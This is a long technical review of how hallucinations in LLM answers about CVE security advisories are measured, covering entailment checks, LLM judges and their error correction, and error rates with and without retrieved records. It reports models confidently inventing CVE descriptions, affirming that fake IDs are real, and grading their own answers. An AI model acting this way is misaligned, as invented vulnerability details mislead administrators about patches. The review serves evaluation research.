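An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the first text is the source entry and the second is a claim from an answer, these outcomes match the labels "correct", "contradicted" and "unsupported". Checking for entailment is closer to what a human grader does than measuring similarity is.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and checks each against source passages of several sizes. The method flags the whole answer if even one claim is confidently contradicted. This rule suits questions about fixes, where one false version number can leave a server exposed.

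Long sources make answers harder to grade automatically. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the texts a hallucination detector has to compare differ in length from those in ordinary entailment datasets. *HALT-RAG* (2025) handles length by splitting the texts into non-overlapping windows of 320 tokens. The 28-word description of CVE-2016-3722 fits into one window, but splitting a long vendor notice could separate a version number from its product.

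Entailment models may also get inferences wrong when they depend on technical knowledge. A model that doesn't connect 0f05 with syscall would mark a correct description of the KVM flaw as unsupported. To reject "Jenkins 2.1 is safe", a model has to infer that 2.1 came before 2.3. A short program that compares version numbers is more reliable for claims about versions.

Another approach turns the answer into questions and looks for their answers in the source. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) includes this approach in its comparison. For example, "Jenkins 2.2 fixes the flaw" becomes "Which version fixes the flaw?", and the answer is wrong if the source gives 2.3. Because the questions come from the answer, this method can't detect an LTS version that the answer leaves out.

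### Faithfulness to the supplied text

When a model answers from retrieved text, evaluators often measure faithfulness:

faithfulness = claims supported by the supplied text / all claims in the answer.

An answer can be faithful to the retrieved passage and still be wrong. Suppose someone asks what CVE-2016-3722 lets an attacker do and which versions fix it. The search returns the description of CVE-2016-3726 without its ID, which can happen when a program splits records into passages. The model answers, "It lets attackers send users to another website. Jenkins 2.3 and LTS 1.651.2 fix it." The passage supports all three claims, so faithfulness is 3/3, or 100%. But the answer describes the wrong flaw, because CVE-2016-3722 lets users lock each other out.

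Context recall, the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the retrieved text, can reveal the failed search. Here the reference answer has three claims (the lockout and the two fixed versions), and the passage contains only the versions, so context recall is 2/3, or 67%. Correctness, measured against the right record, is also 67%. An evaluator should report all three measures and separately check that the retrieved record has the ID in the question.

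Faithfulness also doesn't measure omissions, and the formula gives 0/0 for an abstention because an abstention has no claims. A true statement from the model's memory lowers the score if the supplied text doesn't contain it.

Averaging scores over claims can also hide a serious error. Kandalam and colleagues' judge gives a claim 1 point if the text supports it, 0.5 if it is plausible but not fully verifiable, and 0 if it is unsupported. It then converts the average to a five-point scale, where anything above 0.9 gets the top score. An answer with ten supported claims and one that gives an invented fixed version averages 10/11 = 0.91, so it gets 5 out of 5. Oukelmoun and colleagues' rule would flag the answer for that one claim if it clearly contradicted the source.

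### Language models as judges

An LLM judge reads the question, the answer, the saved entry and a set of grading rules, and returns a label. It can handle paraphrases, partial answers and technical terms that simpler methods can't. The judge should be given the entry because it would otherwise be checking the answering model's memory against its own.

Recent estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. In *HALP* (2026), a GPT-4 judge agreed with the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers about images. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT judges missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in answers from mental health chatbots. OpenAI's o3 found all of the omissions, but only 18.6% of the answers it flagged had one.

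The mental health study also shows why accuracy is a poor way to rate a judge. SAC3, an older detection method, reached 86% to 90% accuracy by classifying every answer as free of hallucinations. A judge that detects no errors could score just as high on answers written with the record, if few of them contain errors.

The difference between the studies is probably due in part to the task. An expert can check an image, whereas good therapeutic advice is partly a matter of opinion. Most CVE fields are also easy to check, but "What should I do about this flaw?" is more open-ended. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is closer to answering questions about advisories because it covers answers based on supplied text. Its detector missed 203 answers that people had marked as hallucinated, and agreement was poor among the automatic judges it used to measure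 the remaining errors.

Kandalam and colleagues tested a judge on security advisories, which none of these three studies did. They compared the judge's scores with those of the two annotators and used conformal prediction to estimate how far apart the scores might be on new answers. The method sorts the differences between judge and human scores on *K* graded answers from smallest to largest and takes the difference at position (1 − *α*)(*K* + 1), rounded up. With 100 answers and *α* = 0.1, this is the 91st smallest difference. If that difference is half a point, about 90% of the judge's scores on similar answers should fall within half a point of a person's.

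The bounds were mostly tight, but the test contained few bad answers. The human graders' average correctness score was above 4.7 out of 5 for 21 of the 23 attributes, so a judge that always gave 5 would also have agreed with them closely. Kandalam and colleagues then used a different judge to grade five models, whose answers about patched versions averaged below 2. The earlier test provides little evidence of how well either judge recognizes bad answers.

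### When one model writes and grades

In ProveRAG, the same model finds the information, writes the answer and grades it. Fayyazi and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o-mini, with its randomness setting at zero. For grading, the program retrieves the ten most relevant passages from NVD, CWE and the pages that NVD links to. The model must then return three things:

- a value, "TP", "FP" or "FN" (accurate, hallucination or omission);
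- a rationale, which explains the choice;
- the provenance, which consists of matching or conflicting passages from the answer and the sources.

If the answer contains a hallucination, the grading model must quote the false part and the closest passage in the sources, or state that there is none. For an omission, it quotes the whole answer and the missing information. These quotations let a person check a verdict quickly.

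A grader's rationale and quoted evidence can expose a bad verdict. When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own account of CVE-2024-0267, it returned "FN" (false negative), but its rationale was only that the vulnerability was known and had a certain identifier, and the source passage it quoted was "New CVE Received from VulDB". Neither shows that the answer left anything out. Llama also sometimes gave several verdicts for one answer until the researchers added an instruction to give only one.

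A model that grades its own answers may repeat the misreading that caused an error. GPT-4o-mini rejected most of the answers it had written without retrieved text, but it had sources when grading them that it lacked when writing them. The risk is greater when both steps use the same sources, because a misleading page can then affect both the answer and the grade.

ProveRAG's judge could also be too strict. Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge that, when given long texts with many possible details, it sometimes marked largely correct answers as hallucinations or omissions because they differed from some of the material. They reviewed accurate verdicts by hand but don't report how often the judge was right, so readers can't correct the published rates for its mistakes. They also added Aqua, another vulnerability database, to both the writing and grading steps, so some of the improvement that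 followed may come from the change in what the judge compared the answers with.

### HalluCVE and agreement between models

*HalluCVE*, a 2026 benchmark, combines four signals in a Hallucination Index:

- entailment scoring, which tests whether one text supports another;
- lexical factual alignment, a comparison of wording;
- self-reflection, in which a language model acts as judge;
- consensus divergence, which measures how far models' answers differ.

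Its abstract doesn't give a formula or weights, or mention a check against human labels. The weights could change the score a lot. Suppose an answer gives the wrong fixed version, and its four signals, in the order above, are 0.9, 0.12, 1 and 0, where higher means more suspicious. A simple average gives a score of 0.51, but weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.77. The five models' mean indexes, which ranged from 0.480 to 0.820, therefore shouldn't be read as percentages of false answers.

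A combined index can also penalize a model for admitting that it doesn't know. "I have no details of this CVE" shares few words with the record and isn't supported by it, so two of the signals might count it as a hallucination. Graders should remove abstentions before computing the index. Learning the weights from hand-graded answers is also better than choosing them by judgment. HALT-RAG trains a classifier on entailment scores and word overlap, then calibrates its output so that it can be used as a probability.

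Agreement between models is the weakest of HalluCVE's signals because models can share errors. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about the level for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, both will be wrong on 19.5% (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7). They may also choose the same wrong value, especially if it is a common one such as a CVSS score of 7.5.

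Grading by consensus among models can penalize a correct answer. If four models learned the old vendor name for CVE-2016-3722 and answer "CloudBees", a fifth that correctly answers "Jenkins" will look wrong. Asking one model the same question several times has the same weakness. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that self-consistency checks fail when a model is overconfident about a false fact.

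Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In *RAL2M* (2026), a study of automated customer service, the two judges that agreed most had a kappa of only 0.46, and each was right about 60% of the time. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two models give different NVD scores for the same flaw and CVSS version, at least one is wrong, and a person can check those scores first.

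### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator measures a judge's errors by running it on answers that people have already graded, excluding any used to write its instructions. The evaluator then calculates the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of hallucinated answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound answers it passes. A judge that flags 85 of 100 hallucinated answers and passes 95 of 100 sound ones has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95.

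If *π* is the true hallucination rate, the judge's observed rate *p* consists of hallucinations it catches and sound answers it wrongly flags:

*p* = *π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

*π* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

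If the judge flags 20% of answers, the corrected hallucination rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15/0.80 = 18.75%. In a set of 1,600 answers, 300 would be hallucinated and 1,300 sound. The judge would catch 255 of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 65 sound answers, for a total of 320 flagged answers, or 20%.

The correction is small here because the 45 missed hallucinations nearly cancel the 65 false alarms. At other rates it matters more.

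| Condition (constructed) | True rate | Rate the same judge would report |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 60% | 53% |
| Answering with the record | 2% | 6.6% |

When the record is provided, most of the answers the judge flags are false alarms. The judge's grades also understate the benefit of retrieval, showing about 46 points instead of the true 58.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction in 10,000 simulated evaluations for each of 21 true rates. At all but a few of these rates, confidence intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The paper's formulas treat a correct answer as the positive result, so counting hallucinations requires swapping sensitivity and specificity.

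The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Suppose the judge in the example graded 400 answers and the evaluator tested it on 200 others, half of them hallucinated. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 25%. Hand-grading 200 random answers instead of using the judge would give a narrower interval, about 14% to 25%. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, its interval would be only slightly narrower than the one from hand-grading. An LLM judge may therefore save no work on a test of a few hundred questions. It is more useful when the same evaluation will run many times.

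The right mix of answers in the judge's test reduces uncertainty. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, 200 hand-graded answers in this example should include about 140 sound ones and 60 hallucinated ones, because false alarms add more uncertainty than missed hallucinations.

The correction can also give a negative rate. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5% of answers even if none were hallucinated, so an observed rate of 3% gives a corrected rate of −2.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar points in different reviews of the same paper, sets negative estimates to zero. For advisories, a zero obtained this way shouldn't be reported as an absence of hallucinations.

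### Testing the judge with and without retrieval

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the hand-graded answers and on the rest. This assumption may fail when comparing answers written with and without the record. An answer from memory may name the wrong product, while one written with the record may leave out only the word "LTS", which is harder to notice. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 for answers from memory but 0.60 for those written with the record, with a specificity of 0.95 for both. If 10% of the answers written with the record are hallucinated, the judge will flag 10.5%. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity for answers from memory gives 6.9%, which makes retrieval look better than it is.

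*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this mistake can reverse a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, compared with 1 for random guessing.

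The evaluator should therefore hand-grade a random sample from each condition and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each. Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, usually worked better with such samples. It starts from the human graders' rate and adjusts it using the judge:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample).

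The weight *λ* depends on how good the judge is, and would be about 0.76 for the judge in the earlier example. If people find hallucinations in 17% of a sample, and the judge flags 18% of the same sample and 20% of all the answers, the estimate is 17% + 0.76 × 2% ≈ 18.5%. With a poor judge, *λ* falls toward zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains valid when hallucinations are more common in the hand-graded set than in the test, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. This helps when an evaluator reuses old labels. It matters less with a fresh random sample from each condition, where PPI++ is the safer choice. PPI++ still can't make up for a very weak judge. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. With a judge that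 poor, grading more answers by hand would be a better use of the evaluator's time.

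## Measured error when the model answers from memory

The most direct way to test a model's memory of advisories is to give it a CVE ID and nothing else. Abdullah and colleagues did this with ChatGPT between April and June 2024. They drew 100 real IDs at random from GHSA and added their 100 fake ones. For each ID, they asked ChatGPT for a title, product, severity, weakness code, date and description. They don't name the version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI offered several at the time.

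The evaluator found 96 of the 100 answers about real IDs believable, and 97 of the 100 about fake ones. A believable answer is therefore no evidence that the vulnerability exists. If a reader thinks an ID has an even chance of being real and then sees a believable answer, the chance is still 0.96/(0.96 + 0.97), or about 50%.

For the real IDs, the evaluator also compared ChatGPT's descriptions with the originals. The evaluator rated 95 of the 100 descriptions "Totally Different", 3 "Quite Different" and 2 "Somewhat Different". The 95% interval for the share of totally different descriptions runs from 89% to 98%, so a larger sample would probably have given a similar result.

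These figures cover only the descriptions. The study has no separate results for severity, product or weakness code, and a model that describes the wrong flaw can still guess a severity rating such as "moderate" correctly. The evaluator also did not check whether the wrong descriptions matched other real vulnerabilities, so the 95% can't be divided into misattributions and inventions.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether each fake ID was real, and it said all 100 were. This question made it easier to answer "no" or "I don't know" than the prompt for the advisories did. The researchers attribute the result to a failure to express uncertainty rather than a complete failure of the model, but the effect on a user is the same.

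### From a description back to an ID

Abdullah and colleagues then reversed the task and asked ChatGPT to name the CVE ID for an advisory. They counted an answer as right only if the whole ID matched.

| Advisory given to ChatGPT (2024) | Result for 100 advisories |
|---|---|
| Real advisory from GHSA | 94 correct IDs |
| ChatGPT's own advisory for a real ID | 1 original ID recovered |
| ChatGPT's own advisory for a fake ID | 10 IDs that exist, 90 that don't |

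The study did not test whether the drop from 94 to 1 occurred because ChatGPT could give the ID for a description but not the description for an ID, and there are simpler explanations.

The CVE ID may have been in the text. The sample advisory printed in the paper starts with a line containing the ID, and the paper doesn't mention removing that line before this test. If the line stayed in, ChatGPT only had to copy the ID. Even without it, a real advisory names a product and version numbers, which are much better clues than a year and a serial number.

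The score of 1 also depends heavily on the earlier failure, because nearly all the generated descriptions had nothing to do with the original flaws. If ChatGPT had described CVE-2016-3722 as a memory flaw in an image library, a human expert would not have identified it from that description either. The score mostly reflects how far the generated descriptions had strayed from the records, so it isn't a 99% error rate in naming IDs.

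A fairer comparison would use the same real records in both directions, with the ID deleted from the text. It would also check whether each wrong ID belonged to a similar flaw.

Wrong IDs also appear in public, and jericho.blog's *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine* collects examples from Twitter. Transilience, which sells AI agents for cyber defense, and Fletch AI both repeatedly posted wrong IDs. UNDERCODE NEWS, whose profile advertises AI analysis and fact checking, announced a flaw in Apache HTTP Server under a bogus ID. Trending Tech News gave a wrong ID and tagged the wrong vendor, Cisco.

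These cases can't provide an error rate because the post doesn't count correct announcements. The evidence that AI caused the mistakes is indirect. It rests largely on how the companies describe their products, and jericho.blog concedes that people get plenty of CVE numbers wrong too. The mistakes are still harmful, because an administrator who looks up the Apache flaw under the bogus ID will find nothing or the wrong record. According to the post, nobody else seemed to notice or care enough to reply.

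### Questions about flaws disclosed after the cutoff

In 2026, *HalluCVE* tested five models on 1,000 CVE entries dated from 2022 to 2026, covering both sides of the knowledge cutoff. The abstract calls the models "state-of-the-art" but does not name them. Their mean Hallucination Index ranged from 0.480 to 0.820. A higher value means the answers look more suspicious by the benchmark's four signals, but the index does not measure the share of answers that are false.

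For vulnerabilities from after the cutoff, the rate of confabulation (inventing plausible details) reached 100%, and models often answered confidently instead of declining. The 100% is a maximum and doesn't apply to all five models, although the abstract describes the behavior as nearly universal.

An older test shows that models can differ greatly when answering from memory. In *SECURE*, Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to help write 466 true-or-false statements about CVEs published in 2024. They tested seven models whose training data ended before 2024. When the prompt left out the CVE record, they counted only "don't know" as correct, which the prompt offered as an option. They also included the record in the prompt and asked the models whether each of the same statements was true.

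| Model, tested in 2024 | Answered true or false without the record | Correct with the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 78% |

How accurately a model answered with a record was a poor predictor of whether it would abstain without one. Llama 3 70B was slightly more accurate than the smaller Llama 3 model when it had the record, but far more likely to answer when it didn't. The rank correlation between abstaining without the record and answering correctly with it was only about 0.43, and with seven models this could be due to chance. Bhusal and colleagues also found that the abstention test had the weakest correlations with their other tasks. High scores on ordinary security benchmarks may therefore be weak predictors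 of how readily a model invents records.

The middle column counts some true guesses as failures, so it is not a hallucination rate as defined here. For example, exploiting CVE-2024-0017 requires user interaction, so a model that guessed "true" was correct but still failed the test. If half the statements were true and GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed blindly, about 46% of its responses would have been false rather than 92%.

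Most of the errors in this test came from agreeing with the statement. The error rate on open questions such as "What is CVE-2024-0017?" could be lower, because there is no statement to agree with, or higher, because the model has more room to invent a product, a version and a score.

Unlike most others, this test can't be affected by a faulty reference answer, because "don't know" is the right answer when the record is missing. Berriche and colleagues found that the answer key for CVE-2024-5048 seems to wrongly list remote code execution as a possible impact, which affects the last column of the table but not this test.

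A model could also have passed the test by using the year in the ID. If its training data ended in 2023, it could decline any question about an ID that starts with CVE-2024. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini did well because of stronger safeguards, but the test can't distinguish a general ability to recognize missing knowledge from a simple rule about dates. Such a rule wouldn't help with an obscure flaw from 2016. It can also be misapplied, as when GPT-4 cited its 2021 cutoff in reply to McClanahan and colleagues' questions about flaws from 2016 to 2018.

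### Tests that supply the description

The cutoff appears to matter much less when the prompt describes the vulnerability. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, presented at a workshop in February 2026) compared 192 CVEs from before August 2023 with 192 from after the start of November 2023. The study used three small models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

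The models had to make the four judgments in CISA's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a scheme for deciding which flaws to fix first:

- whether anyone is exploiting the flaw;
- whether attackers can automate the attack;
- how much technical damage it does;
- how much it threatens the organization's mission and people's wellbeing.

The researchers combined 12 prompting techniques with three imaginary organizations and ran everything three times, for a total of 124,416 queries. They graded the first three judgments against CISA's data and the last against the risk level they had assigned to each organization.

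The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive classifications that are right) with recall (the share of the real positives that it finds). A perfect score is 1. The mean was slightly higher for the newer CVEs, which the models could not have seen in training, than for the older ones (0.437 versus 0.393). The difference of 0.044 has a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.093 and a p-value of 0.075, so the results are compatible with no difference.

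Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated or conflicting reports in the training data interfere with judgments about older flaws. This is plausible because records do change after publication, but the researchers could not inspect the training data. The explanation also poorly fits their results for the fourth judgment, where Gemini did worse on the newer CVEs with every prompting technique, even though the right answer depended on the organization in the prompt rather than on the CVE. Something else must therefore differ between the older and newer CVEs, perhaps the amount or wording of the supplied text.

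The study and CTIBench both measured how well models classify a text. In CTIBench, four of the five models scored slightly worse on the older descriptions. Neither result implies that a model given only an ID would do equally well on IDs from before and after the cutoff.

Some errors persist even when the model has a description of the vulnerability, because it still relies on its training for the scoring rules. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (October 2026) tested a model without extra training for the task. For each CVE, the model wrote a CVSS vector, a score and a severity label. The score matched the one calculated from the model's own vector in only 3.4% of cases, and the label matched the score in 37.0%.

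The model gave the right severity label for 20.8% of 2,000 CVEs, while choosing at random among low, medium, high and critical would have been right 25% of the time. Calculating the severity from the model's own vector raised accuracy to 43.5%, still well below the 65.3% of a simple method based on word frequencies.

Using a program to calculate the score from the model's vector makes the answer consistent but not necessarily more accurate. The scores the model wrote were off by 1.58 points on average, while those calculated from its vectors were off by 2.08. A mismatch between score and vector shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

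In 2024, Bhusal and colleagues tested the arithmetic alone by giving models 100 CVSS vectors and asking for the scores, which a short program can calculate instantly and exactly. GPT-4 Turbo was off by 0.81 points on average and Mistral 7B by 1.82. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain its steps reduced its error by 21%, but explanations could make the task take up to 35 times as long.

### Newer models as security advisors

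In *Red-Teaming Claude Opus and ChatGPT-based Security Advisors for Trusted Execution Environments*, first posted in February 2026, Mukherjee and Mukherjee tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 208 prompts. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that should keep data safe even if an attacker controls the operating system. The prompts covered how this hardware works, what it protects against and how to defend it, and 24 were attempts to get help with attacks.

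One measure is the overconfident error, a wrong answer that neither expresses doubt nor tells the user how to check it. Rates by topic ran from 2% to 5% for ChatGPT and from 1% to 9% for Claude. Claude did better on questions about how the hardware works but worse on defensive measures (8%, against 2% for ChatGPT) and on explaining attacks (9%, against 3%). Administrators are most likely to act on advice about defenses, so an average across topics would hide the more serious errors.

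Before the researchers added any safeguards, 17% of prompts produced a failure from ChatGPT and 14% from Claude. These rates are high partly because the researchers put each prompt to the models in several wordings, sampled several answers and recorded a failure if any answer failed. If a model fails independently on 2% of answers, for example, ten answers to one prompt will include at least one failure 18% of the time. A user who asks once should therefore expect a lower failure rate.

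This study counts any invented CVE ID, patch, feature or setting as a "mitigation hallucination" and doesn't count the IDs separately. Most of its prompts are requests for explanations of well-documented technology, whereas Abdullah and colleagues asked for the contents of individual records. Because of these differences, the fall from 95% to a few percent doesn't measure progress between 2024 and 2026.

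When Mukherjee and Mukherjee added reference documents to a setup that already filtered out disallowed requests, the failure rate fell from 13% to 10% for ChatGPT and from 7% to 6% for Claude. This is only weak evidence that the documents helped, because the reported spreads of these rates were 2 to 3 points, about as large as ChatGPT's change and larger than Claude's. With all the safeguards on, including a fixed answer template and automatic checks, the rates were 2% for ChatGPT and 4% for Claude.

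The newest models named in these studies, ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both now have successors. The 2024 results for bare CVE IDs can't substitute for testing current models, especially since leading models now differ so much in how readily they guess on general-knowledge questions.

### How errors differ before and after the cutoff

When a model has no advisory record to consult and the flaw was disclosed after its training cutoff, its hallucination rate depends almost entirely on how often it tries to answer. For older flaws, the rate also depends on how much the model remembers. The hypothetical figures below show how this can reverse the expected pattern.

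| Constructed case | Questions attempted | Correct, of attempts | False answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws from before the cutoff | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| Flaws from after it, model answers as before | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Flaws from after it, model declines recent IDs | 10% | 2% | 10% |

The model in the last row gives far fewer false answers about new flaws than about old ones because a recent year in the ID leads it to decline to answer. The year gives no such cue for an obscure flaw from 2016, so a low error rate on recent IDs is no reason to trust the model's answers about older ones.

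Abstaining also loses fewer correct answers for flaws published after the cutoff than for older ones. On a new flaw, a model without the record loses only a few lucky guesses, but on an older one it may lose an answer it would have recalled correctly. Evaluators should therefore report correct answers and abstentions separately for the two periods.

The causes of wrong answers also differ between older and newer flaws. Only older flaws allow a model to repeat a value that was once in the official record, such as "CloudBees" as the vendor for CVE-2016-3722. NVD's change log can reveal this kind of error. Misattribution can happen in either period, and Bhusal and colleagues suspect that some of their models applied details of known CVEs to new ones.

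Remembering that a vulnerability exists may not be enough to prevent such confusion. In its experiment with wrong records, *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* also measured how much the answers drew on the supplied text and how much on training, and the pattern was almost the same as with the right records. If the models had memorized the individual records firmly, the wrong text should have conflicted more with what they had learned.

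Abdullah and colleagues' results can't be separated into results for advisories published before and after ChatGPT's training cutoff. They drew their real IDs from all of GHSA without sorting them by date, and without knowing the version of ChatGPT, readers can't tell which IDs came after its cutoff. Some of the 95 totally different descriptions may concern flaws that were absent from ChatGPT's training data, and others may concern flaws that appeared there many times.

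## Measured error when the model is given retrieved records

Simoni and Saracino's *Cybersecurity with LLMs and RAGs*, from around 2024, compares models' answers about one vulnerability with and without web search. The vulnerability, CVE-2019-15949, is in the network-monitoring program Nagios XI and lets attackers run commands with full control of the server. Without search, GPT-4 placed the flaw in phpMyAdmin, GPT-3.5 in the Apache HTTP Server and Mixtral 8x7B in a tool called Imminent Monitor. A version of GPT-4 with web search correctly named Nagios XI and the affected versions (before 5.6.6).

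They tested only this case with search, so it can't provide an error rate. They asked GPT-4 and Mixtral 50 CVE questions without search and reported accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, respectively. The 0.51 can't be a simple share of correct answers, because that would mean 25.5 correct answers out of 50. The answers' average similarity to the reference answers was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Mixtral, even though about half were wrong.

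Another of their examples suggests why a record helps models give correct identifiers and version numbers. They asked two small models for the CVE ID behind EternalBlue, an attack on Windows. Mistral 7B correctly answered CVE-2017-0144, but Gemma 2B answered CVE-2017-0152. Both models produced the ID one digit at a time, and Gemma assigned probabilities of 74%, 40%, 28% and 20% to the last four digits it chose. The product is less than 2%, so Gemma was close to guessing. A model with the record in its prompt can copy the digits instead.

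### Scores, products and vectors

McClanahan and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale in 2023. They put the same questions about 540 CVEs to OpenAI's models without search and to Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could search the web. They asked about remedies for 72 of the CVEs.

| Answers graded correct | GPT-3.5, no search | GPT-4, no search | Bing chatbot, GPT-4 with search |
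|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 62 of 540 | 0 of 540 | 528 of 540 |
| All affected products | 4 of 540 | 0 of 540 | 471 of 540 |
| CVSS vector | 26 of 540 | 10 of 540 | 35 of 540 |
| Specific remedy | Not asked | 0 of 72 | 21 of 72 |

Bing's chatbot gave the right score for 98% of the CVEs (Wilson interval 96% to 99%). The measured effect of search on hallucination depends on which model Bing is compared with. GPT-3.5 gave up to 478 false or meaningless scores, against 12 for Bing. GPT-4 declined every question about scores, so adding search raised the number of false scores from 0 to 12 and the number of correct ones from 0 to 528. Reporting only the hallucination rate would make search look harmful in this second comparison, though few administrators would object to the exchange.

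Bing's errors about products were mostly omissions. It gave an incomplete but otherwise correct list for 57 CVEs, a completely wrong list for 2, and no usable product for another 10. GPT-3.5 had named only wrong products for 527 CVEs.

Search barely helped with vectors. Bing gave 269 well-formed but wrong vectors and 236 malformed ones, close to GPT-4's 282 and 248 without search. NVD's entries contain both the score and the vector, so the information was available. The grading required an exact match in format, which might explain some of the malformed vectors but not the 269 wrong ones.

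The chatbot can't have calculated its scores from its vectors. Only 304 of the vectors were well formed, so for at least 224 CVEs it gave the right score with a malformed vector that can't be used to calculate one. It probably found the score in a search result and made up the vector. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* reports a similar mismatch, in which a model's scores rarely followed from its own vectors. A test of retrieval has to grade each field separately, because a correct score is no evidence that the model read the rest of the entry.

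### Remedies and exploits

When McClanahan and colleagues asked about remedies, GPT-4 described the wrong vulnerability 66 times and gave generic advice the other 6 times. It declined every question about scores and products, so whether it abstained depended on the type of question.

With search, the chatbot's answers fell into four groups:

- 16 reported that it had found nothing about the CVE;
- 18 described the right flaw but reported no remedy;
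- 17 advised updating but didn't name a version;
- 21 named the right version.

When given retrieved records, the model made no errors in the 21 specific remedies it gave, which puts the upper limit on the error rate for such remedies at about 15%. A user would have obtained a usable fix only 29% of the time (Wilson interval 20% to 41%), but could have placed more trust in a remedy that named a version.

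Negative answers were less reliable. When asked about available exploits, the chatbot identified the right flaw in 42 of 72 cases. Of these 42, it correctly reported an exploit for 4 and no exploit for 30, but it missed existing exploits for 8. Its reports of no exploit were therefore wrong in 8 of 38 cases, or 21%. (The paper attributes some of these counts to GPT-4, but GPT-4 had given only a stock refusal, and the counts add up to the 42 flaws Bing identified.) The model can't distinguish a failed search from a true absence, and an administrator who reads "no known exploit" may postpone a patch.

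### Summaries of supplied advisories

McClanahan and colleagues also tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on documents that a person had found. For each of 20 CVEs, they collected one set of articles through Google and another from the NVD page and the advisories it links to. They told ChatGPT to summarize the vendor, product, versions, type of flaw and remedy using only the supplied documents. They generated three summaries of each set and checked all 120 by hand.

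ChatGPT got 299 of 300 details right from the Google articles and 292 of 300 from the NVD documents. Of the nine failures, six were missing versions, two were missing vendors and one was a missing remedy. The researchers suggest that results were worse with the NVD sets because these often had few documents, many of which repeated the NVD page.

No hallucinations were found in these 120 summaries, which would normally put the upper limit on the hallucination rate at 3.1%. But the summaries covered only 20 CVEs, and if summaries of the same CVE tend to share faults, the limit could be as high as 16%.

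Four of the CVEs had IDs from 2022 or 2023, after ChatGPT's training data ended, and their summaries had 119 of 120 details right. The cutoff seems to have mattered little once the text was in the prompt. The choice of model also mattered little. On ten of the CVEs, GPT-4 missed 2 of 300 details and ChatGPT missed 5.

Changing the prompt had more effect. When the researchers removed the request to be thorough and the list of details to include, accuracy fell to 95% with the Google articles and 94% with the NVD documents, and several hallucinations appeared, though they don't give the exact number. The prompt still included the instruction to use only the supplied documents, so that instruction wasn't enough to prevent hallucinations.

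The summaries left out a remedy only once, but the researchers had picked documents that contained the information they wanted. Bing's chatbot named a specific remedy for fewer than a third of its CVEs. The tasks and CVEs differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the chatbot mainly had trouble finding remedies rather than reading them.

### Critical flaws from 2024

Fayyazi and colleagues tested retrieval on 482 CVEs from January to July 2024, each with a CVSS score of at least 9.0 and a CWE code. They asked GPT-4o-mini how an attacker could exploit each flaw and how to mitigate it. The model could not have seen these flaws in training because its training data ended in 2023. The same model served as ProveRAG's judge, using NVD and CWE as evidence, and the table gives its verdicts.

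| Text given to the model | Exploitation: accurate / hallucinated / omission | Remedy: accurate / hallucinated / omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 / 400 / 31 | 29 / 335 / 118 |
| NVD | 481 / 0 / 1 | 139 / 49 / 294 |
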